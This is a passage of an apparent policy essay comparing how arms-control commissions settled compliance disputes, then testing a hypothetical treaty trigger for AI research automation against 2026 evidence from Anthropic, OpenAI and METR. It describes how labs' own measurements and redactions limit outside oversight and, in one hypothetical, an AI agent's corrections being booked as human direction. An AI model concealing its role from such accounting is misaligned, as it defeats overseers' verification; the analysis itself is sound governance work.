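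A larger remaining problem was the low-enriched uranium left in the pipes and tanks of a closed plant that had turned uranium hexafluoride into oxide powder. Albright and Stricker estimated the amount at 100 to 200 kilograms, all of which counted toward the limit. The commission had set up a technical working group in July 2016 to consider the problem. Tasnim's *Diplomat* reports that Iran's negotiator, Abbas Araqchi, attributed the eventual solution to months of expert talks.

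In January the Joint Commission (2017) approved a procedure for deciding when this material was unrecoverable:

1. Iran feeds depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, through specified parts of the plant.
2. It continues until what comes out is no more enriched than natural uranium.
3. The IAEA verifies the result, and the uranium still stuck in the equipment stops counting toward the limit.
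4. Iran dilutes any enriched uranium that it has flushed out to the natural level. All the material is outside the limit during the process, but for no more than 120 days.

Iran was also not allowed to build or operate any facility that could recover the residue until 15 years after Implementation Day. This decision was clearly better than the waste decision as reported, because the parties agreed on a physical process and an instrument reading that would settle the matter. They also published the decision within days.

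Iran also gained from the arrangement. Tasnim cites an estimate of 100 kilograms stuck in the plant, a third of Iran's allowance, and Araqchi said excluding it would let Iran enrich more. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* objected that the mixing might be incomplete, leaving uranium that Iran could recover if it built the right facility. Iran is banned from building such a facility, but the ban prevents recovery only while Iran complies with it.

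### What experts and additional parties could do

In the SCC, each government knew which of its own weapons a proposed definition would restrict. The Soviets refused to define a heavy missile while they were developing the SS-19. SAGSI's members also came from countries with interests to protect, but they recommended figures for every country under the model agreement, so it was harder to tailor a number to one country's plans. They could also suggest a figure without committing their governments to it. However, an expert group cannot make governments pay for a better number later, as the unchanged plutonium figure shows.

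The Joint Commission had a different advantage in the IAEA, which could measure the powder plant's output, so Iran and the United States did not have to accept each other's readings. A neutral inspectorate might also have helped in the dispute over the 9M729's range, but only if Russia had given it access to the missile.

Because the commission had several members, it could also keep meeting after the United States left the deal in May 2018. At a meeting in June 2019, the remaining members asked experts to find practical ways for Iran to export its surplus uranium and heavy water, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint Commission discusses practical solutions to Iran deal* (2019). But Iran wanted relief from the sanctions that the United States had reimposed, and the remaining members could not provide it. Within days of that meeting, Iran announced that it had passed the 300-kilogram limit.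 An unnamed source had told an Iranian news agency that Iran would soon breach the limit because the commission "could not satisfy Iran's just demands", according to Israel National News.

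## What the successful cases share and where the others differ

The Joint Commission took about six months to agree on a test for the uranium left in Iran's pipes. Russia and the United States argued for eight years over whether converted American launchers were "incapable" of firing missiles, and never agreed. The entries below compare twelve of the disputes. Times run from the first formal question unless the entry names another starting point.

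| Dispute | Source of the doubt | What outsiders could observe | Military stakes | Instrument | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-5 radar | Uncertain purpose, undefined term | Radar signals during missile tests | High if testing went further | SCC question, then agreed statement | Weeks to stop, almost 4 years to define | Tracking stopped, term defined |
| SS-19 missile | Undefined term | Missile's size, after long analysis | High | SCC talks, then SALT II | Over 4 years | Soviets kept the missile |
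| III-X silos | Hidden fact | Outside of the silos | High if they were launchers | Soviet explanation, checked by US intelligence | About 2 years | Question closed |
| Minuteman shelters | Uncertain purpose, hidden fact | Roofs, not the work beneath | Modest | Shared view, then SALT II text | 6 years after the larger shelters appeared | Shelters removed |
| Late dismantling | Missed deadline | Launch sites and submarines | Low | Soviet admission, pause in sea trials | Months | Backlog cleared |
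| Krasnoyarsk radar | False account of purpose | Location and direction | High | SCC, then ministers and leaders | 6 years | Soviets admitted violation, dismantled radar |
| Theatre missile defences | New technology, undefined term | Flight tests | High | SCC agreed statements | Almost 4 years | Never in force |
| 9M729 missile | Hidden fact | Tests, but Russia disputed the range | High | SVC and other meetings | 6 years | Treaty ended |
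| New START conversions | Undefined term | Altered parts, not how fast crews could restore them | Low | BCC talks | 8 years | Unresolved at expiry |
| New START telemetry | Details left open | Demonstrations and recordings | Low | BCC agreements | Under 2 years from signature | Rules adopted |
| "Significant quantity" | Undefined term | Nuclear material under inspection | Indirect | Expert advice to the IAEA | About 2 years from the experts' first meeting | Figures still in use |
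| Iran's uranium residue | Unclear coverage | IAEA measurements | Moderate | Joint Commission decision | 6 months from the working group's creation | Test adopted |

### Four explanations of success

A case can fairly be called a success if the doubt ended, the treaty survived and the complaining government did not simply drop its objection. The SS-19 settlement does not meet the last condition.

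Low stakes do not fully explain why governments settled some disputes and not others. They agreed on telemetry rules, which mattered little, but they also resolved the dispute over the III-X silos, which would have wrecked the Interim Agreement if they had been launchers, as suspected. The New START conversions remained in dispute although they mattered little militarily.

What a government would lose by backing down explains these outcomes better than the importance of the weapon does. The Soviets lost some data by switching off an air defence radar during missile tests, whereas giving up the SS-19 would have meant losing a major new missile. In the III-X case they had to give up nothing, because the silos were what they said they were. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a government tempted to cheat would have to weigh the military gain against delays, expense, the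 lower reliability of a weapon it could not test properly, and the political damage if it was caught. A government deciding whether to stop has to weigh much the same things, but it has already spent some of the money.

Independent observation helped in the case of late dismantling, where American analysts could check the Soviet figures. The Americans could also see the Krasnoyarsk radar and tell that the Soviet explanation for it was false, but this gave Moscow no reason to act, and they waited six years.

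A government that tries to comply may still have trouble convincing others if they cannot observe what it does. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, describe how the Reagan administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check planned space-defence tests against the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. The unit concluded that the hardware could not work as an ABM component, usually because of limits on its power or design. Its rules were classified, so no Soviet lawyer had seen them, and outsiders could not necessarily see the limits either. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the Americans would have accepted the same assurance from the Soviets.

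A third explanation is that the accused government needed a way to change course without humiliation. The Americans gave up their shelters while denying that they had concealed anything. Buchheim thought the Soviets cared a great deal about the appearance of balance. In his summary of their view, an agreement "must look bilateral". But in the Krasnoyarsk case the Americans rejected every face-saving proposal, and the Soviets eventually made a public admission. In the 9M729 dispute, Russia could easily have cancelled the programme without admitting anything while it was still denying that the missile existed, but it did not.

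Balance can also make compliance questions harder to settle. Graybeal advised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee against tying the settlement of one compliance question to another, and later events support him. The Soviets tried to trade the Krasnoyarsk radar against the American radars in Greenland and England, which gave the two governments more to argue about. The American refusal to conclude START while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood was a different kind of linkage because it withheld something the Soviets wanted.

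That points to the last explanation, that leaders settled disputes when they wanted the treaty to last. Krasnoyarsk fits it well. The New START conversions fit less well, because both governments valued the treaty enough to extend it for five years, and the extension removed whatever pressure there was to settle. Clinton and Yeltsin also wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, but their agreement on theatre defences depended on legislatures they did not control.

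This reasoning risks being circular if the only evidence that leaders valued a treaty is that they settled a dispute about it. For Krasnoyarsk, at least, Soviet internal papers and the American records of the talks provide separate evidence. Across the cases, how much a side would have to give up best predicts whether a commission could handle a dispute by itself. When a side would have to give up a lot, its leaders had to want something enough to make the concession.

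### Why the commissions issued so few findings

No commission found that a party had broken a treaty in any of the twelve disputes. Everard writes in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation* that an SCC commissioner might act as plaintiff, defendant or negotiator, depending on his instructions, but not as judge. The Soviet commissioners arrived with their positions and statements already written, so Everard thinks the SCC served them more as a channel of communication than as a place to negotiate.

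The clearest findings came from the Soviets' own admissions. In the SCC they acknowledged the late dismantling, and they later admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation to their own parliament. In other cases, governments published accusations on their own authority. These evidently did little to settle the disputes. Chayes and Chayes note that American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations without making any serious move to leave the treaties.

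More often, the accused government changed what it was doing, or the parties wrote down a shared reading. A change in conduct is quicker, but it leaves the disputed word as vague as before. A written reading takes longer and can guide officials who did not take part in the talks. In the SA-5 case, the accused government quietly changed its conduct first, and the parties agreed on a written reading later. That order was probably easier because neither government was defending a current activity when they argued about the definition.

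A commission could have more authority than this. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the International Monetary Fund, whose founding agreement lets its governing board interpret the text. The board used that power to settle a central question for the fund, deciding without an amendment that a loan could depend on the borrower's economic performance. The SCC and the BCC could not have made a comparable decision over one party's objection.

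### Discussion or punishment

Chayes and Chayes argue against the view that governments keep treaties only while doing so serves their interests. They assume that states generally tend to comply, but admit that nobody can prove it. For example, they ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible because governments shape treaties to suit themselves before signing, and because officials usually follow an established rule rather than weigh its drawbacks every time.

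On their account, much apparent non-compliance has causes other than a decision to cheat. The wording may be unclear, the government may lack the means to comply, or the required changes may take time. They treat these causes as legal defences, so if the other parties accept one, there is strictly no violation. A treaty therefore needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as American police tolerate driving slightly over the speed limit. Critics call this the "managerial" theory because it treats non-compliance as a problem for the parties to manage together, mainly by discussion.

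The theory describes the SCC's ordinary work well. Washington accused the Soviets of violations each year, and Chayes and Chayes thought every accusation except the one about Krasnoyarsk was open to reasonable argument. They also thought more detailed drafting would not end such arguments, because precise rules create loopholes and someone then has to keep revising and interpreting the rules. Graybeal gave a similar warning about exact definitions.

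The SS-19 case fits less well. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that negotiators sometimes choose a formula that each side can read in its own way. But the Soviets had kept "heavy" undefined on purpose, so the vagueness was a result of the disagreement, and discussing the word could not resolve it.

Tolerance may also have done harm. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that the Soviets had tested the ABM Treaty's rule on radar locations before Krasnoyarsk, by building radars as far as 400 kilometres inside the border, and that the lack of an American reaction encouraged them to go further. Cost is enough to explain the choice of Krasnoyarsk, but the Soviets might have thought harder about building there if the Americans had objected to the earlier radars.

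In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that governments choose which treaties to sign, so a good record of compliance may only show that they promised to do little more than they had already planned. Their analogy is a school board member who attends orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music.

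Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes governments act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They argue that deeper treaties usually need stronger enforcement, and illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. If either cheats on an agreed cut, the other can punish it by returning to high tariffs. Threatening to do so for two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent cut. Even threatening to do so permanently cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, such as an interest rate of 5 percent per period.

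SALT was shallow by this measure. The Interim Agreement froze ICBM launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviets finish those under construction. Downs and colleagues calculate that SALT II would have permitted a 50 to 70 percent increase in nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty and START required real cuts, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as deep treaties that worked without enforcement. The Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons Moscow would have kept without the treaties.

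Their counterexample is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. They concede that undefined terms such as "naval base" caused some of its problems, but unclear wording cannot explain why a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

Among the disputes compared here, Downs and colleagues better explain the hard cases. Withholding START was effectively a punishment, and it worked where the threat to end the INF Treaty did not. The political scientist Dai reads their work as showing that fear of punishment for a dramatic breach helped sustain some US-Soviet agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions. If so, the SCC's private discussions may have gone smoothly partly because both governments knew they risked punishment for an open breach.

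But punishment does not help when two governments are willing to comply and unsure what compliance requires. It would not have helped Russian inspectors determine whether an American crew had placed a warhead cover correctly. The BCC needed a measurement for that and found one through discussion. Downs and colleagues might reply that this was an easy problem. It was, but the inspections depended on solving it.

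### What the surviving record leaves out

Some of the hardest questions never reached the SCC because of what the negotiators had chosen to limit. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that in about 1966 American planners switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because their national technical means could monitor launchers more easily. Many of the disputes that later reached Geneva were therefore about large, fixed objects that each side had a reasonable chance of checking. The SCC's record might have been worse if the negotiators had included limits that neither government could monitor.

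The best-documented disputes are also atypical. Graybeal listed thirteen compliance questions from the SALT I years, eight American and five Soviet. The five compared here are the four American questions he considered most important and the only Soviet one he considered real. The others include a Soviet question about an American radar on Shemya Island in Alaska. Serious disputes are more likely to lead to hearings and leaks than doubts the commissioners resolved quickly, so the documented cases may make the SCC look more quarrelsome than it was.

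Doubts that officials never raised could distort the record in the other direction. Graybeal said he knew of no case where the Americans had held back a question to protect intelligence sources. He could not say the same for the Soviets. Other reasons for silence, such as reluctance to embarrass a treaty's supporters, would be harder to document.

How quickly a commission resolved a question depends on the date one counts from. Senator Gordon Humphrey, a critic of SALT, complained that the question of the III-X silos took seven years to resolve, from the first construction in 1970 to 1977. Everard replies that the Americans at first mistook the silos for ordinary missile silos, and questioned additional ones in June 1973, within months of detecting them. Counting from June 1973 gives about four years, and counting from 1975, when the official account of the SCC's discussions begins, gives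 two.

Secrecy makes this worse. Everard quotes Gloria Duffy as saying that outsiders had to assemble scattered evidence and rely on participants' memories. Graybeal said in 1979 that the dismantling procedures remained secret at the Soviets' request. Several of the agreed texts have since become public, but they seldom show what the parties rejected, and the mostly American testimony does little to fill that gap.

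The gap in the public record is wider for New START because the conversion talks remain confidential. Perhaps neither side proposed a workable test for "incapable", or perhaps one did and the other refused it. Better drafting might have prevented the first failure but would have done little about the second.

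## What an AI research automation trigger would leave open to interpretation

A treaty clause on AI research automation would contain several words at least as vague as "incapable" in New START, and AI companies already measure this automation in ways that produce different results.

### An illustrative clause

Consider this clause, which is only an illustration and comes from no actual treaty:

> The obligations in this Part take effect when AI systems carry out most AI research without substantial human direction.

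"Research" may or may not include engineering. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by the company that makes the Claude models, treats engineering, such as writing code and setting up infrastructure, as a separate category. The choice matters because AI systems are much better at the engineering than at the scientific work. CSET's definition also leaves unclear whether safety research counts, since it may or may not make a model more capable.

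The word "most" leaves open what should be counted. Candidates include tasks, working hours, lines of code and money, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. Lines of code are the easiest to count but probably the most misleading. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. But Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR has argued that more code does not speed up research by the same proportion. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to zero, the researcher can get at most twice as much done, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

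The mix of work also changes as automation proceeds. Once AI makes a task cheap, a company does more of it, and people spend their time on whatever AI still does badly. A count of tasks could then show nearly complete automation even though the researchers were as busy as ever.

"Substantial human direction" is the hardest term to interpret. A researcher might correct an AI agent every half hour, or give it one paragraph of instructions on Monday and read the results on Friday. If choosing the research question counts as substantial direction, AI could do everything else and the obligations would still not apply. A government that wanted to avoid them could easily have a person approve every project.

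The clause also does not specify whether "most AI research" means most of it at one laboratory, in one country or in the world.

### How developers word their own thresholds

AI companies have faced a similar drafting problem in their safety policies, which call for stronger precautions once a model can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes Anthropic's 2025 wording. The table compares that wording with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

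| Company | Threshold based on people's work | Threshold based on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully automates the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Accelerates scaling too much |
| OpenAI | Helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer; at a higher level, outperforms human research scientists | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
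| Google DeepMind | Fully automates any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI's threshold for pace is the most exact, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a generation. None of these policies bases a threshold on the share of research that AI does, so a company could cross every threshold in the table and it would still be unclear whether the illustrative clause applied.

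The companies also make the decisions themselves. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the leadership. Google DeepMind runs its own early-warning tests and reviews the results internally. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive, board and an oversight trust can block big advances. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company can change that policy at any time. A treaty party could not change a ratified clause at will, so it would have more reason to dispute what the clause meant.

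### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that looks almost made for the illustrative clause. Its R&D Automation Index divides the company's AI research and development into several hundred kinds of task. Each month Claude rates how much of each task AI performs, using Slack messages and other internal records. The ratings follow a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explain the upper levels:

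- **Level 3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **Level 4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **Level 5:** AI identifies a problem, works out what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person.

Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. If supervising Claude's work counts as substantial direction, none of Anthropic's research met the clause's description. If it does not, 26 percent did, which is well short of "most".

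That could change quickly. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, reports that Claude led 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 percent of the work in the months from March to August. If the share kept growing by nearly five points a month, as it did between May and August, it would pass half early in 2027. Six months of data from a prototype are a weak basis for a forecast, but they suggest that the share could rise far enough to make the meaning of "most" irrelevant while two governments were still arguing over it.

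The ratings are also less reliable than the percentages make them look. Globaia reports that Claude gave the same rating as Anthropic's staff 59 percent of the time and came within one level 97 percent of the time. Two employees rating the same task gave it the same rating only 35 percent of the time. Even a one-level error on the six-level scale matters here, because the answer depends on the difference between levels 3 and 4. At least 64 percent of the work was at level 3. If reviewers moved two-fifths of that work up one level, Claude would be leading about 52 percent of all the work.

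These were colleagues with no treaty obligations at stake, so American and Chinese officials would surely agree less often, and each side could honestly defend its ratings. Anthropic has asked for outside verification and shared definitions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to bring in third-party evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. But for the August figures, Anthropic designed the index, supplied the records and used its own model to rate them.

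### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI instead announced that it had reached a milestone. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, the company said it now had an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, including some that a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish.

This definition assumes human direction, which the illustrative clause excludes, so the clause would not apply even if OpenAI's claim about its intern were entirely correct. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

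By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Agents therefore accounted for about 76 percent of the combined total, which is "most" by any ordinary meaning. But an hour of an agent's running time is not equal to an hour of a researcher's work, because the agent may spend it waiting for a program to finish or pursuing an idea that its user then throws away. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

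OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeeded. An AI classifier examined sessions whose outcome it could establish and sorted them by how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

An intervention might be a change of plan or a one-line reminder, so the figure alone does not show whether the human direction was "substantial". The figure also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which probably include much of the open-ended research. Four to eight hours is much less than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition.

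Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, measured it and graded the result. The complaint is fair, although OpenAI itself published the unflattering intervention figure and called its measurements preliminary.

### Two papers and their original authors

The most direct outside test of open-ended research gave a much less impressive result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing power for experiments and full web access to produce a paper worth publishing. The agents could not look up the answers because the original papers were unpublished. The original authors,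 who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

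Under the illustrative clause, this is close to a clear "no". The agents worked without substantial direction but did not produce research of the required standard. However, there were only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have favoured their own methods. Stronger models have also come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

A government that wanted to conclude that the trigger had been met could choose a different test, such as blind peer review. In 2025, one of three papers written by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop where reviewers did not know which papers were AI-generated. Kirgis and colleagues think blind review is weak evidence because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS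 had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Governments would presumably care more about how fast AI is improving than about who does the research. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

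METR published its own findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

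The main measurement is an index combining scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

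Whether the pace had "doubled" also depends on whether the clause counts every cause of faster progress or only AI. The clause would arguably have taken effect if it counted every cause, but probably not if it counted only AI. If the pace rises from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's findings into its own model and got about 1.7, according to Globaia.

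The same estimates can be applied to the illustrative clause if "most AI research" is read as most of the progress. At a pace of 2, AI supplies 0.8 out of 2, or 40 percent. At 3 it supplies 1.6 out of 3, or 53 percent, and at 1.3 only 18 percent. The clause would therefore be met at some values in METR's range and not at others. This arithmetic is rough and holds the 80 percent guess constant, but refining it would not remove the uncertainty.

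Whether the trigger had been met would also depend on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. If a treaty required a *sustained* doubling, one year of data would hardly be enough, since it would fit a single jump about as well as a lasting acceleration.

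Experts who had seen the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the thresholds in its own policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy at Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a separate report on where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating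 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Outsiders could not settle the disagreement because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. This is a problem for a treaty because a government might have to give a rival useful research methods to prove that it had not reached the trigger.

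Staff surveys would be easier to share but are much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR also objected, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

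That objection applies even more strongly to the illustrative clause. METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The pace of AI development could therefore double, or double again, without the obligations taking effect, because people would still be directing the work.

### Five ways to count

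The table applies the clause to the 2026 evidence, keeping the question of "most" separate from the question of human direction.

| What the parties count | Evidence | Does AI do "most"? | Without substantial direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | "Large majority" written by Claude at Anthropic | Yes | Unclear, since a code count does not record direction |
| Working time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | Yes | Doubtful, given how often people intervened |
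| Tasks | Claude led 26 percent at Anthropic in August | No | Yes, if supervision does not count as direction |
| Whole research projects | Authors rejected both papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Contribution to progress | About 18 to 53 percent, from METR's estimates | Undecided | No, mostly assistance |

A government whose companies were ahead would want to count whole projects, and one trying to catch up would prefer to count code or working time. Both could quote accurate figures. Operational criteria like those the SCC wrote for radar tests in 1978 would have to commit the parties to one of these counts, or a combination, before either knew which would favor its side.

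Counting tasks at level 4 seems the most promising of the five because it covers both the amount of work and the degree of supervision. But the parties would need independent raters and an agreed list of tasks, weighted by importance. Without weights, a company could split routine programming into a hundred tasks and list "choose the research programme" as one.

### One laboratory or a whole country

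Suppose one laboratory does a fifth of a country's AI research, and AI leads 60 percent of the work there but 20 percent elsewhere in the country. AI then leads most of that laboratory's research but only 28 percent of the country's. A trigger based on the national share would let the laboratory automate much more of its work before any obligation applied. A trigger based on a single laboratory's share would take effect sooner, but the first company to reach the threshold would trigger obligations for all the others, and a company could try to stay below it by moving its most automated work into a subsidiary.

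National figures would also be hard to produce, because Anthropic reports shares of tasks and OpenAI reports agent-workdays, which can't be soundly added together. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trailed its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, which would make 1.4 the better guide to progress in general. Alternatively, the other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

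Some laboratories have ties to more than one country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so the parties would have to decide whether its research counted as British, American or both.

A rival government would see even less from outside. Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Part of METR's evidence came from three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, and METR could study their scores only because Anthropic had invited it in.

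## Could a commission apply the trigger without renegotiation?

A commission could probably write the definitions that the illustrative clause lacks, much as the SCC did for radar tests in 1978. It would be harder for a commission to bring the obligations into effect on a particular day over a government's objection. The SCC and the BCC had no such power, so the negotiators would have to include it in the original treaty.

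### A sample mandate and agreed statement

Both texts below are illustrations for a treaty between the United States and China. The mandate would be part of the treaty:

> 1. The parties establish a Commission, which acts by their agreement. It meets every three months, and within seven days if either party asks.
> 2. The Commission considers compliance questions and related ambiguous situations. It adopts operational criteria for the trigger, and may revise them if the revision does not affect substantive rights or obligations.
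> 3. A panel of nine technical experts assesses each laboratory listed in the annex every month. Each party names three members, and the UN Secretary-General names three from other countries. The panel decides by two-thirds of the members in office.
> 4. If the panel reports that a laboratory meets the criteria, the obligations take effect for both parties 30 days later, unless the Commission agrees otherwise.
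> 5. If the Commission cannot agree on what a term means, the panel's reading applies until the Commission replaces it. If a laboratory refuses access, the panel may presume that it meets the criteria.

The commissioners would then sign an agreed statement:

> 1. A laboratory meets the trigger when both of these criteria hold:
>    - *Share of work.* In two consecutive monthly assessments, AI systems led more than half of the laboratory's research and development, measured by the task weights in the annex.
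>    - *Completed projects.* In a trial within the past six months, the laboratory's most capable system completed at least six of ten unpublished research projects without human intervention, to a standard that outside reviewers accepted.
> 2. An AI system leads a task if it works from a written goal and no person changes its plan or method along the way. Approving a task beforehand or accepting the result afterwards is not substantial human direction.
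> 3. Work done only to test or secure existing systems does not count, unless the laboratory uses the results to train a more capable system.
> 4. Either party may bring a new ambiguity to the Commission. The panel gives its reading within 14 days, and the Commission then has another 14 days to agree on a different reading.

The first criterion counts tasks, as Anthropic's index does, but with agreed weights and outside raters. The second is there because a laboratory could automate much routine work without its AI producing any good research. The exemption follows the 1978 rule on instrumentation radars, which protected only equipment that had no other use.

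The boldest step is reading "most AI research" as most of the research at one laboratory. The words allow this reading, but a senator who had understood them to mean a whole country's research could fairly object. The President could avoid that objection by giving the Senate the draft statement along with the treaty.

The commissioners could not add a criterion for how fast AI is improving without an amendment, because the clause does not mention pace.

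### A disputed laboratory

Suppose an American laboratory does 100 points of work a month under the agreed weights. It claims 20 points as exempt security research and reports that AI led 34 of the other 80. Its best system has already passed the trial, so only AI's share of the work is in dispute.

China objects that AI agents also ran 10 points of experiments, which the laboratory recorded as human-directed because a manager had approved each one. Under paragraph 2, approval does not count as direction, so the panel adds those points to AI's share. China also says that the laboratory used some of its security research to train its next model. The panel finds that this is true of 10 of the 20 points of security research, which therefore lose their exemption. But people led all of the work in those 10 points, so counting it brings AI's share back under half, even though the panel accepted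 both of China's objections.

A member of the panel then notices that in 5 points of the supposedly human-directed work, the corrections came from a second AI agent, which the laboratory had trained on its researchers' past corrections. The drafters had not anticipated this. The laboratory says the agent was applying its researchers' judgement, but China says no person changed anything. The commissioners cannot agree, so the panel's reading applies, and the panel counts only corrections that a person made.

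| Stage | Points AI led | Points counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's report | 34 | 80 | 42.5% |
| Approved experiments added | 44 | 80 | 55.0% |
| Wrongly exempted research added | 44 | 90 | 48.9% |
| Corrections by the second agent discounted | 49 | 90 | 54.4% |

If the next month's figure is also above half, the panel reports that the laboratory meets the trigger. The American commissioner, who under the SCC's rules could have kept disagreeing, could complain with some reason that experts had decided a national security question over his government's objection.

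### Getting a dated yes or no

The SCC rarely issued rulings, but a trigger needs a date so that companies know when to stop a training run or open their records.

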